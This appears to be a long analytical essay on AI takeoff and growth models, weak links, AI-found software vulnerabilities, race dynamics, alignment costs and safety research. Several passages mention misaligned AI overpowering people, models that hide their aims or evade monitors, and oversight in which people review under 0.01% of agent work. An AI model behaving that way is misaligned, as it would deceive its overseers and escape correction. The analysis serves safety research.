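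Forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds none. This is compatible with the Full Takeoff Model, which forecasts what AI could do if organisations adopted it. Davidson estimated that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion, or 1% of that. But revenue depends on how much people use AI, so it can't show whether AI is able to do 20% of cognitive tasks. Nobody can check the forecast of a three-year takeoff without knowing when AI reaches that level.

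### Where safety could enter

The difficulty of making AI safe could matter in several places in the Full Takeoff Model. For example, AI that developers can trust with every task might need ten times as much training as AI that can merely do every task. The gap would then grow from 10,000-fold to 100,000-fold, and takeoff would last about two and a half years longer at the pace in the simple calculation. Davidson's inputs don't separate these two kinds of AI, so a system that can do a task counts as having automated it even if developers can't trust it.

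The model also leaves out decisions about deployment. It puts AI to work as soon as it is capable and there are enough chips to run it. Davidson discusses this omission in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. If AI is aligned, it might go from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100% in about three years, but its actual use might take about ten years to spread from 20% to over 95% because of caution and resistance from workers. If AI is misaligned, its impact could instead jump when AI systems realise that they can overpower people, because human decisions would no longer limit what they do.

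The model can't produce that jump. Davidson says the model can't predict when AI will become superhuman at deception, or whether misaligned AI would kill everyone. It can calculate when AI could replace all human cognitive work, and Davidson thinks that by then AI could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to.

Developers might also stop if they see danger. In the Full Takeoff Model, better AI only makes people invest more. A user can set investment to grow more slowly, but no event in the model, such as an accident or a failed safety test, can cause that slowdown. Davidson's personal forecasts allow for ordinary testing before release, but not for an unusually large effort to slow down, such as a delay of more than six months because of catastrophic risk.

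GATE comes a little closer, because investment responds to conditions and users can try out policies. But the interactions it describes are among investment, automation, innovation, growth, computing and algorithms, and none involves AI that resists its developers. In the AI Futures Model, which tracks coding, research taste and experiments, misalignment has no effect on any of them.

A proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, shows what the missing link might look like. Laboratories would adopt common limits and cross each one only when they had become good enough at understanding and monitoring AI. In a takeoff model, the size of the next training run would then depend on progress in oversight as well as on money and chips. The limits would rest partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan, who discusses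 the proposal, points out that this measure doesn't capture reinforcement learning, so a laboratory could stay below such a limit while its models kept improving through reinforcement learning, which accompanied the acceleration of 2024.

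## Does slow economic growth mean slow danger?

Jones no longer expects the dangers of AI to arrive as slowly as its economic benefits. In his slower simulation with Tonetti, AI adds only half a percentage point to annual growth by 2075, which might seem to leave decades to make it safe. Jones at first took comfort from this, reasoning that if weak links hold back the benefits for twenty or thirty years, they should hold back the dangers too. In an interview for Stanford's business school (McDowell 2026), he explains why he is probably more worried than he was a year earlier.

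### Building a chain and breaking one

If AI makes 17 links of a 20-link chain infinitely strong, the other three still limit the chain's strength. Large economic benefits likewise have to wait until machines can do nearly everything. But someone who wants to ruin the chain has to break only one link. In 1986, the failure of a $25 rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, although thousands of other parts worked. AI that is superhuman only at software could therefore already help someone attack a power grid or, in Jones's examples, the financial system or a virology lab.

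The production function from the first section shows how large the two effects could be. Suppose output depends on 20 equally important tasks. In the middle column of this table, AI makes 17 of them unlimited. In the last column, an attack cuts one task to a tenth of its normal level. Nobody moves between tasks in either case.

| σ | Output when 17 tasks become unlimited | Output when one task falls to a tenth |
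|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | rises 2.3-fold | falls 65% |
| 0.5 | rises 6.7-fold | falls 31% |
| 0.9 | rises 26 million-fold | falls 12% |

When tasks are poor substitutes for each other (low σ), the benefits of AI are smaller and disruptions do more damage. Anyone who forecasts slow growth for this reason should therefore also expect the economy to be easy to disrupt.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the loss might be temporary while the gain would last. If engineers restored the task within a week, a 65% fall in output would reduce the year's total by a little over 1%. The harm from an attack depends heavily on how quickly people can repair the damage, and they can't undo deaths from a pandemic.

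Harmful projects may also involve fewer tasks than useful ones. Suppose AI can do nine out of ten tasks, and each project is a random set of tasks. AI could then complete 73% of three-task projects, but only 0.5% of fifty-task projects. Real projects aren't random sets of tasks, and a short one may include a very hard task. But someone who wants to cause harm can look for a project without such a task, while a carmaker has to do everything a car requires.

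Jones adds that the number of people with access matters. Nuclear weapons have been manageable so far partly because very few people can launch them. If eight billion people each had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the world should expect eight catastrophes a year.

### How research can speed up without the economy

Jones's examples involve AI that people misuse or that turns on them. An acceleration inside AI laboratories could also bring danger while output grows slowly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which improves algorithms, from broad capability, which raises output, and narrow capability could advance quickly while broad capability lags.

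Research accelerates if p, the exponent from the first section, is above 1, meaning that a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the speed of further progress by more than 1%. This condition does not depend on broad capability.

For broad capability to accelerate too, p plus a second term must be above 1. A 1% improvement in algorithms raises broad capability by some percentage, which may shrink as algorithms improve. The second term is the rate at which that percentage changes.

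Suppose p is 1.4, as in the earlier example where software becomes about 1,000 times as efficient in a year and a half, and the effect on broad capability shrinks by 0.6% with every 1% improvement in algorithms. The total is then 0.8. By the end of the year and a half, the growth rate of software efficiency is 16 times its starting level, but broad capability is growing at only a quarter of its original rate. If a 1% improvement in algorithms at first raised broad capability by 0.01%, the whole thousandfold gain would raise it by less than 2%.

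A shortage of data might shrink the effect like this. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so more training might be enough to make AI better than people at designing algorithms, but it might not be enough for practical work that leaves few records to learn from. Results are also easier to check in some fields than in others. A laboratory can quickly measure whether a new algorithm cuts the cost of training, but a company may need years to find out whether it chose the right site for a factory. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

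They also call their clean division a strong simplification. An AI system that only optimises algorithms might discover how to learn a new job from very few examples, and narrow progress could then quickly become broad. In that case, GDP would give little warning until shortly before AI could do most work. Narrow capability can also be dangerous by itself, because the tasks that are easy to check include much of programming, and so probably parts of hacking.

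### Capability and output in 2026

In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation. One is an efficient method for linear programming whose number of steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. The other disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional shape. GeekRadar then reported on papers dated 4 December in which an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology.

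Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

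These figures fit the distinction between narrow and broad capability, but they are weak evidence for it. Brookings' *Research on AI and the Labor Market Is Still in the First Inning* points out that lasting effects would probably take years to appear in output or productivity data. GDP also misses much of what people gain from cheap or free services. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that generative AI is worth substantially more to consumers than it earns companies in revenue. A proof in topology has no market price, so it would add almost nothing to GDP however much skill it took.

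Fast GDP growth can also be misleading. Axios reported that the American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, partly because companies were investing in AI. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the AI it runs does anything useful or dangerous.

### Software security as a test

Software security can test Jones's asymmetry, because finding flaws in code is a narrow skill at which AI has become very good, and an attacker may need only one flaw. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published vulnerabilities by 13 November 2026. Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of what it is seeing to AI-assisted searches for flaws. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds other causes, including old backlogs and closer attention to open-source projects.

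According to VulnCheck, the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. That sounds reassuring, but if the total doubles and the share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws doubles too, here from about 670 to about 1,400. Other counts show smaller increases:

- Researchers at Cisco Talos, whose work Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, describes, found that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%.
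- Google counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, as Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports. At that pace, the total for 2026 would be about two thirds higher.

The share of published flaws that are exploited is hard to interpret. The website Zero Day Clock tracks both published and exploited flaws but deliberately does not calculate the share, because the catalogue of published flaws has grown partly through a rule change that lets more organisations add to it. If the extra entries are mostly minor, the exploited share could hold steady or fall while serious flaws become more dangerous.

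Official lists can also miss attacks. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes attacks on OpenEMR, a free medical records system, after VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in it on 8 November. VulnCheck had set up decoy copies in seven countries. Attackers began exploiting five flaws within a day, and the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks over the next 23 days. None of the OpenEMR flaws had appeared on the US government's list by early December.

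Even so, attackers have not exploited most of the new flaws. Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 vulnerabilities, up from about 100 a month before June, and attackers had exploited one of them by the time of release. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quotes a VulnCheck researcher who concluded that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them. To profit from a flaw, an attacker still has to write working attack code, reach a vulnerable machine and do something worthwhile there.

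The results support a modest version of Jones's argument. The number of exploited flaws rose by between a third and two thirds, or perhaps doubled, in a year when productivity rose 2.1%, so this kind of harm increased before the economic benefits arrived. But exploited flaws grew no faster in number than known flaws, and none of these counts measures damage, since one flaw in a payment system could cause more damage than a thousand in obscure programs.

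### What could slow the harm?

Defenders can use the same AI as attackers, and often use it first. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and its developer finds and fixes 95 of them. An attacker with a 50% chance of finding each of the other five would find at least one 97% of the time. But if the attacker's AI can find only the flaws that the developer's AI has already found, the attacker has nothing left to exploit. Cisco Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through the stock of old code.

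But defence has weak links of its own. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* reports that people are the bottleneck, because AI can find more flaws than analysts can verify and patch. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to deal with flaws that one Anthropic model had found. It also describes a week of outages at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator, which suggested that rushed patches were breaking things.

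Publishing a fix can also help attackers, since comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI for this more than for finding new flaws. Defenders have little time to respond, according to data from the security firm Rapid7 covered in Pogorelec (2026), *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. A company that takes a month to test and install a fix would be too late for most of these attacks, however good its AI is at finding flaws.

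Other harms have bottlenecks in the physical world. Making a biological weapon, for example, takes laboratory skills as well as a design. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

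Weak links help protect people from this kind of harm, because an attack is also a chain of steps, and a step that AI can't help with limits it just as it would limit a factory. But the trial tested novices, so its results can't rule out that AI helps trained biologists, and its models were more than a year old by late 2026. Jones concedes that a terrorist might need a laboratory and that most attempts would probably fail, but notes that AI could design a hundred viruses instead of one. More designs would help only if the attacker could also make and test them. The asymmetry he describes is therefore most convincing for harms that take place entirely on computers.

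Another reply is that AI research needs money, which ultimately comes from real output. If AI adds little to the economy, companies will eventually be unable to pay for ever more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this among the best arguments against a lasting acceleration. For example, if spending starts at 1% of output and doubles every year while the economy grows 2% a year, it will exceed half of output after six years.

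But six years is a long time compared with the year and a half in the earlier example, which needed no new chips. If AI has no effect on output, the economic loops in Cunningham and colleagues' model disappear, but the loop in which AI improves algorithms keeps its full strength. AI companies also fund most of their spending from investors rather than revenue, so for now their budgets depend more on AI's expected earnings than on its actual earnings. If slow growth disappointed those investors, it could slow AI research well before the economy reached any physical limit. Local opposition, which stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, could do the same.

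### When would GDP give a warning?

GDP is most useful for detecting dangers that require AI to spread through the economy. If machines replaced most workers, or robots began to build the chips that run more AI, output would probably rise quickly and labour's share of income would fall. Growth that stayed far above 2%, and came from using AI rather than building data centres, would be good evidence that the weak links were disappearing.

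Slow growth is not good evidence of safety. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, a future in which growth explodes and one in which it fades look the same for about 75 years. Statisticians publish GDP figures only once a quarter and revise them later, and software could become 1,000 times as efficient in the time it takes to publish six quarterly figures.

Laboratories could provide earlier warnings. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithms are improving inside the companies, how research spending divides between people, experiments and running AI systems as researchers, and what share of technical advances AI produces. A sharp rise in the growth rate of effective compute would be another signal. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that this rate would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%.

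For misuse, the most informative measures would follow the steps of an attack. In software, these include the time between the publication of a flaw and the first attack, the time companies take to install the fix, and the damage done in between. In biology, researchers could repeat the novice trial with each new generation of models, and run it with trained biologists too. A clear improvement in the participants' results would be a warning even if GDP had not changed.

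## What changes when making AI safe costs something?

If making AI safe takes a fixed share of research effort, AI progress slows but can still accelerate. If that share has to grow as AI improves, the acceleration can disappear. The growth models covered so far mostly leave out the effort needed to make AI trustworthy, so they can't show this difference.

Erdil and Besiroglu's review includes the difficulty of alignment among nine possible obstacles to explosive growth. They argue that if AI were impressive in the laboratory but unreliable in use, companies would gain little from deploying it widely. For example, language models sometimes make up correctly formatted references to papers that don't exist. As long as they do, a person has to check their work wherever facts matter. Companies might also build AI that makes fewer decisions by itself because they fear what a more independent system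 would do. Human decision-making would then limit growth.

In Erdil and Besiroglu's equations, alignment difficulties work like a group of tasks that machines can't do. They think misalignment could plausibly prevent growth of 30% a year if it kept people in 25% of tasks and σ were about 1/3. Their formula then gives an eightfold rise in output, which would still be explosive if it took less than about eight years but would mean growth of only about 7% a year if it took 30. They consider both the 25% and the 1/3 pessimistic, and judge alignment difficulties "unlikely" to block explosive growth.

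Their argument covers problems that companies notice. A model that makes up references annoys customers, so its developer loses money until it fixes the fault. But a system that behaves well in every test while pursuing other aims gives its developer no such reason to act, so a company can decide not to pay for protection against that kind of failure.

### A fixed cost and a growing cost

The research loop from the earlier sections can be used to estimate how much an alignment cost would matter. The calculation below is an illustration made for this text, not a published result. It assumes that AI does all the research, the stock of chips is fixed, and software efficiency at first doubles every 4.5 months. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the return to research is 1.2, which matches the estimate by Davidson and Houlden. With no alignment cost, software becomes 1,000 times as efficient in about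 2.7 years.

Now suppose a laboratory permanently assigns a share s of its AI researchers to safety. The workforce for improving software falls from CA to (1−s)CA, and every waiting time grows by a factor of

(1−s)^(−λ)

At s = 20%, this factor is about 1.14, so the thousandfold gain takes 3.1 years. Because λ is below 1, removing a fifth of the researchers slows progress by only about an eighth. Progress still accelerates, as in the first section's example of a diverted workforce, because s does not affect the exponent of A.

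*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites two real proposals of about this size. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to align superintelligence. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Assigning a third of the AI workforce to safety would lengthen the 2.7 years to about 3.4.

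The cost could also rise as AI improves. More capable systems might need more testing for each hour of useful work, perhaps because they do things that are harder to check or get better at hiding their faults. One way to represent this is to let the usable workforce grow more slowly than software efficiency:

L = C A^(1−τ)

The exponent τ (tau) sets how fast the usable share shrinks. At τ = 0.25, the laboratory loses 16% of its remaining usable share each time efficiency doubles. Half the workforce is unusable by the time software is 16 times as efficient, and 82% by the time it is 1,000 times as efficient. With this L in the idea equation, the growth rate of software efficiency is

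δ C^λ A^(λ(1−τ)−β)

Progress accelerates only if λ(1−τ) is greater than β. Here λ(1−τ) is 0.45 and β is 0.5, so the acceleration disappears.

| Alignment cost | Time to a 1,000-fold gain | Time to a 1,000,000-fold gain | Doubling time after the 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 years | 4.1 years | 2.3 months |
| Fixed, s = 20% | 3.1 years | 4.6 years | 2.6 months |
| Fixed, s = 50% | 4.1 years | 6.1 years | 3.4 months |
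| Growing, τ = 0.25 | 4.5 years | 10.8 years | 6.4 months |

Giving up half the workforce from the start delays the first thousandfold gain by about as much as giving up a growing share. After that, progress is nearly twice as fast if the share stays fixed at half, and the gap keeps widening.

In general, acceleration continues if τ is below 1 − 1/r. When r is 1.2, the limit is about 0.17, so the laboratory can lose at most about 11% of its usable share at each doubling. When r is 1.9, the highest estimate Chan and colleagues use, it can lose up to 28%. Nobody has measured τ. A laboratory could estimate it by comparing the labour and computing it uses to test and correct each new generation of models with the useful work those models do.

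Assuming a fixed stock of chips overstates these delays. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a takeoff in which a laboratory's computing power doubles every six months. Halving the share that goes to capability research lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 22.1, or by 23%, because the slower laboratory has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage. With a fixed stock of chips, the same equation would give an increase of 41%.

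### When people must approve the work

A laboratory might instead insist that people approve certain research steps, however good AI becomes. By Tadepalli's ceiling formula, this would limit progress surprisingly little. At a σ of 0.61, the ceiling is about 370 times human-only capacity if people keep 10% of tasks, and 6 times if they keep 50%. With a λ of 0.6, progress could be about 35 times as fast as without AI in the first case, and 3 times as fast in the second.

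Real oversight may not fit this formula. A σ of 0.61 implies that extra work on other tasks can partly make up for a shortage of approvals. If no experiment can start and no model can be deployed until someone signs off, σ is closer to 0, and the two ceilings fall to 10 times and 2 times.

The formula also leaves out how well people do their share. A reviewer who approves everything unread has still done the task, and output rises as much as it would after a careful review. The leading AI companies have kept people in the loop partly by letting them see only a tiny fraction of the work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report by the safety organisation Apollo Research, estimates from company disclosures that people review less than 0.01% of what AI agents do inside these companies. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts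 a week, and people look at about 50 of them.

Approval takes time as well as labour. Pistillo and colleagues quote a report from Anthropic that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for a person to respond. Without the waiting, each session would finish five times as fast. Total research would probably rise by less than that, because the company can run other sessions on the same chips while one waits. But some research has to happen in sequence, so its delays add up.

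Keeping people involved also becomes more limiting as AI takes over everything else. When σ is 0, cutting the human share from 50% to 45% raises the ceiling by 11%, while cutting it from 10% to 5% doubles it. A laboratory therefore has the most to gain from dropping human approval near the end of this process, when its AI is most capable and a mistake could do the most damage. Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push companies to do this.

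### Why competitors might not pay

A company that spends money on safety could fall behind rivals that don't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem, in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability between 0 and μ (mu), with all values equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is high, capability affects who wins more than lowering safety does.

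A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1−e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, two things happen:

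- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, because a working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1−e to everyone else. The expected gain is εse/μ.
- If it would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n, a disaster is now more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

Teams keep cutting safety until the loss equals the gain, which happens at

s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams and both μ and e at 1, s is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams' enmity falls by half, both choose full safety and the risk disappears.

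More information makes the race more dangerous. If each of the two teams learns its own capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. The weakest teams then take the biggest risks because they have little chance of winning otherwise. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found a similar pattern in people. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The experiment was only a game, but it suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on the model's assumption that teams calculate perfectly.

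Armstrong and colleagues leave out time and resources. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, when the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so powerful AI arrives sooner and catastrophe becomes more likely. Once there are enough firms, they keep racing even though achieving powerful AI has a negative expected value for them.

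A firm can't escape a catastrophe by staying out of the race, so joining can be rational. Suppose, using invented figures, that three firms are racing, with a 20% chance of a catastrophe that would cost every firm $100 billion, including any that stayed out. A fourth firm expects to lose $20 billion if it stays out. If it joins, the risk rises to 22%, but it gets a one-in-four chance of a $40 billion prize if there is no catastrophe. Its expected loss falls to about $14 billion, so it joins, although it would rather nobody raced. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the researchers work, says this may help explain why some heads of AI companies call for regulation while spending billions on the race.

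Limits on computing power don't always help in this model. More resources per firm always speed up the race, but when there are few firms, they may also make it safer, because the firms can put more of them into safety too.

### Would rivals follow a company that slows down?

If one company could convincingly commit to being slower and safer, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect its competitors to slow down too, but in Gan's race model, rivals slow only part of the way. With two similar laboratories, restraint by one always encourages restraint by the other. With three, this happens only if the prize is worth more than three times what each laboratory keeps whether it wins or loses, and with five, the prize must be worth more than 15 times that amount. One company's restraint would therefore be less likely to spread in a crowded industry.

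The three laboratories in Gan's main example finish the takeoff in 18 months when they race, but would take 69 months under a common rule on speed that served their joint interest. Requiring each laboratory to devote 25% of its computing to safety, instead of 5%, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, while the common rule lowers it to about 6%. The 75% is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project. Gan also sets the strength of competition to make racing laboratories put half their computing into capability research, so the model can't be evidence that competition is that strong. It is more useful for showing that laboratories can have the same incentive to race even when they must devote more computing to safety.

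In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that the advantage of being first can lead firms to release AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But competition may also make firms wait to learn from what happens to their rivals, and then too few enter the market.

Even a laboratory without rivals has to decide where to get the computing power for safety work. In Gan's paper on this choice, taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety researchers more time to prepare for each one but makes customers wait for better models.

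It is better to take computing from the use where doing so removes more risk for each unit of service customers lose. At Gan's baseline, that use is capability research if less than 63.5% of computing would go to customers after the takeoff. It is also capability research whenever such research takes more than about 64% of computing today. According to one leading laboratory's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, the computing should come from capability research, which is also the use that a company in a race would least want to cut.

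### Does alignment pay for itself?

The race models assume that safety work slows teams down. If alignment made AI more useful, companies would pay for it even without an agreement or rule requiring it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's score would then rise with its safety level, s, and every team would choose full safety.

There is good evidence that some alignment work has commercial value. OpenAI trained a small version of GPT-3 to follow instructions and found in 2022 that people preferred its answers to those of the original model, which was more than 100 times larger. The idle Claude sessions suggest that trust is still worth a lot in 2026, since a company that could safely leave Claude unsupervised could remove most of the waiting. Stopping AI from making up references, Erdil and Besiroglu's example, would also be valuable because it would let AI take over more tasks.

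In the illustration of the research loop, a benefit of this kind makes τ negative. Suppose a laboratory can use only half of what its AI researchers produce today, and better alignment gradually raises that share to 100% while software becomes 1,000 times as efficient. Then τ is about −0.1, and the thousandfold gain takes 2.3 years instead of 2.7. While the usable share is rising, progress accelerates if r is above 0.91, rather than above 1. Alignment that makes AI more productive overall therefore speeds up takeoff, which leaves less time to find problems that cause no trouble in ordinary use.

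Companies have less reason to pay for solving those problems. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish models in commercial use from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. If a developer can't tell the difference, its customers probably can't either, and they won't pay extra for the safer model. Companies already rely on AI for research, although people at the leading companies openly say that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough.

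The two sides are mostly describing different failures. Customers will pay for a model that doesn't make up references or ignore instructions, so fixing those failures probably earns a developer more than it costs. Nobody has shown that this is also true of fixing a model that hides its aims, and the race models' assumption is most plausible for this kind of failure.

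## Does safety work keep pace, and what does slowing down buy?

A growth model can forecast when AI will reach some capability, but the danger depends on how well people can understand and correct AI by then. AI that can evade its monitors would be safer if it arrived in 2028, a year after researchers learned to detect evasion reliably, than if it arrived in 2032, a year before they learned to. A later date helps only if researchers use the extra time to narrow the gap between what AI can do and what they can understand and correct.

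### A second idea equation

Safety research can have an idea equation of its own:

dS/dt = δₛ Lₛ^λₛ S^(1−βₛ)

S stands for how well people understand and can correct AI systems. Its units are chosen so that safety keeps pace with capability when S grows as fast as software efficiency, A. Lₛ is safety research effort, and λₛ and βₛ are the safety counterparts of λ and β.

Suppose AI does all the capability research on a fixed stock of chips. AI also does a share f of safety research, and a fixed number of people do the rest. With σ at 1, a 1% larger AI workforce raises safety effort by f%. Dividing one idea equation by the other removes time from the problem, and each doubling of A eventually brings

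(β + fλₛ − λ)/βₛ

doublings of S. Safety keeps pace if this number is at least 1. If it is negative, S approaches a ceiling while capability goes on rising.

Nobody has estimated these parameters for safety research, so the table only illustrates how much they matter. It uses the previous section's values for capability, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, also sets λₛ to 0.6, and starts A and S at the same growth rate.

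| Who does the safety research | βₛ | Gain in S when A has risen 1,000-fold | When A has risen 1,000,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does all of it | 0.5 | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
| AI does all of it | 1 | 62-fold | 2,000-fold |
| AI does half | 0.5 | 71-fold | 1,450-fold |
| People do all of it | 0.5 | 12-fold | 23-fold |

In the last row, S can never rise more than 36-fold, because capability would reach infinity in a little over five years and human researchers can make only limited progress before then.

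In the first two rows, assigning twice as many AI researchers to safety would make safety research about 50% faster. This is a one-off gain that doesn't change how many times S doubles for each doubling of A. A laboratory that starts with a small safety team can catch up by enlarging it, but if safety research benefits less from better AI, the laboratory has to keep enlarging the team.

In Gan's published model, safety knowledge also grows alongside capability, but with a different equation. Safety knowledge depends on the share of computing that goes to safety, and each unit of knowledge lowers the risk from all later models by the same percentage. In the baseline, better AI eventually makes capability research ten times as fast but doesn't make safety research more productive. This assumption about f is pessimistic, and the model's estimates of the benefit of a delay depend on it.

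### Will AI speed up both kinds of research?

Ord thinks self-improvement would probably speed up the work that creates risk more than the work that reduces it, and cites Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) for this point. Ord's examples of what might fall behind are technical safety research, deliberation inside companies, and society's ability to understand and respond. A board still needs time to discuss a decision when its AI researchers work a hundred times faster. In the equation, such tasks keep f below 1.

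The best reply is that much of safety research is AI research, done with the same computers and methods. Chan and colleagues expect risks and countermeasures to keep pace with each other in largely digital fields, because AI could accelerate both. They also report that AI systems have already found better solutions to one safety research problem than human experts did. If that result were typical, the first row of the table would be the right one.

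It is much harder to tell whether a new method has made a model honest or only taught it to look honest than to tell whether a new algorithm makes training cheaper. AI may therefore help less with safety research of this kind than with research on algorithms, and people may have to check more of what it produces.

Capability research also has tasks that are hard to check. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model by separating two kinds of research judgement. One is predicting whether a small experiment will work at full scale, which is fairly easy to check. The other is judging whether a better test score reflects something of real value. If AI's judgement of real value improves only a sixth as fast as its predictions about scale, the model's date for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly every cognitive task moves from June 2027 to February 2029. Hard-to-check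 tasks can therefore slow both kinds of research, and safety falls behind if it has more of them. That seems likely, since a model that hides its aims can pass the tests meant to find them.

Safety researchers also have to study systems that keep changing. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) notes that more capable models begin to show problems that short tests rarely reveal, such as those that appear in large groups of agents or over long tasks. Each new generation of models could then make some earlier findings obsolete, which would have a similar effect to a higher βₛ. Chan and colleagues also warn that people may lose the expertise they need to notice and fix problems if they leave more of the research to AI.

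Ord offers no measurements, and one solved problem is weak evidence for the reply. The reply is convincing for technical work with clear tests, such as finding security flaws. It is much less convincing for deciding whether to trust a system, and it barely applies to deliberation by companies and governments.

Safety research and capability research are also hard to separate. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests requiring companies to spend at least 25% of their computing on safety research and publish the results, so that nobody gains a private advantage by passing off capability research as safety research. Even then, it assumes that this work would advance capability as much as spending another 5% of computing directly on capability research.

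### When is extra time worth most?

The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down late in a takeoff is better than early, because moving too fast is riskier by then and smarter AI can do more safety research in each extra month.

The second reason depends on f. Suppose a laboratory pauses capability research for a month after software has become 1,000 times as efficient. With βₛ at 0.5, if AI does all the safety research, the percentage gain in S that month is about twice what it would have been at the start. If AI does half, the gain is about the same as at the start, and if people do everything, it is less than a third as large. Waiting for AI to solve the safety problem is therefore a poor plan unless AI can do most of that work, including the checking.

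A delay can also free computing power for safety. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers a laboratory whose computing power quadruples each year and which normally spends half of it on capability research. If the laboratory starts a year late, it can follow its original path, one year behind, with an eighth of its computing power. It could then give safety the other three-eighths it would normally spend on capability research, without taking anything from customers.

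### What did six weeks buy?

Anthropic has tried slowing down on a small scale. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced on 30 November that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He said that no incident had prompted the decision.

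Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

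The estimate assumes that research and development continue during the six weeks. Software becomes about 24% more efficient in that time, given the 4.5-month doubling time from earlier sections. If the stock of chips also grows 3.3-fold a year, a training run of the same length has about 40% more effective compute in January than in November. The January model should therefore be better than the November one would have been, which makes up for much of the delay.

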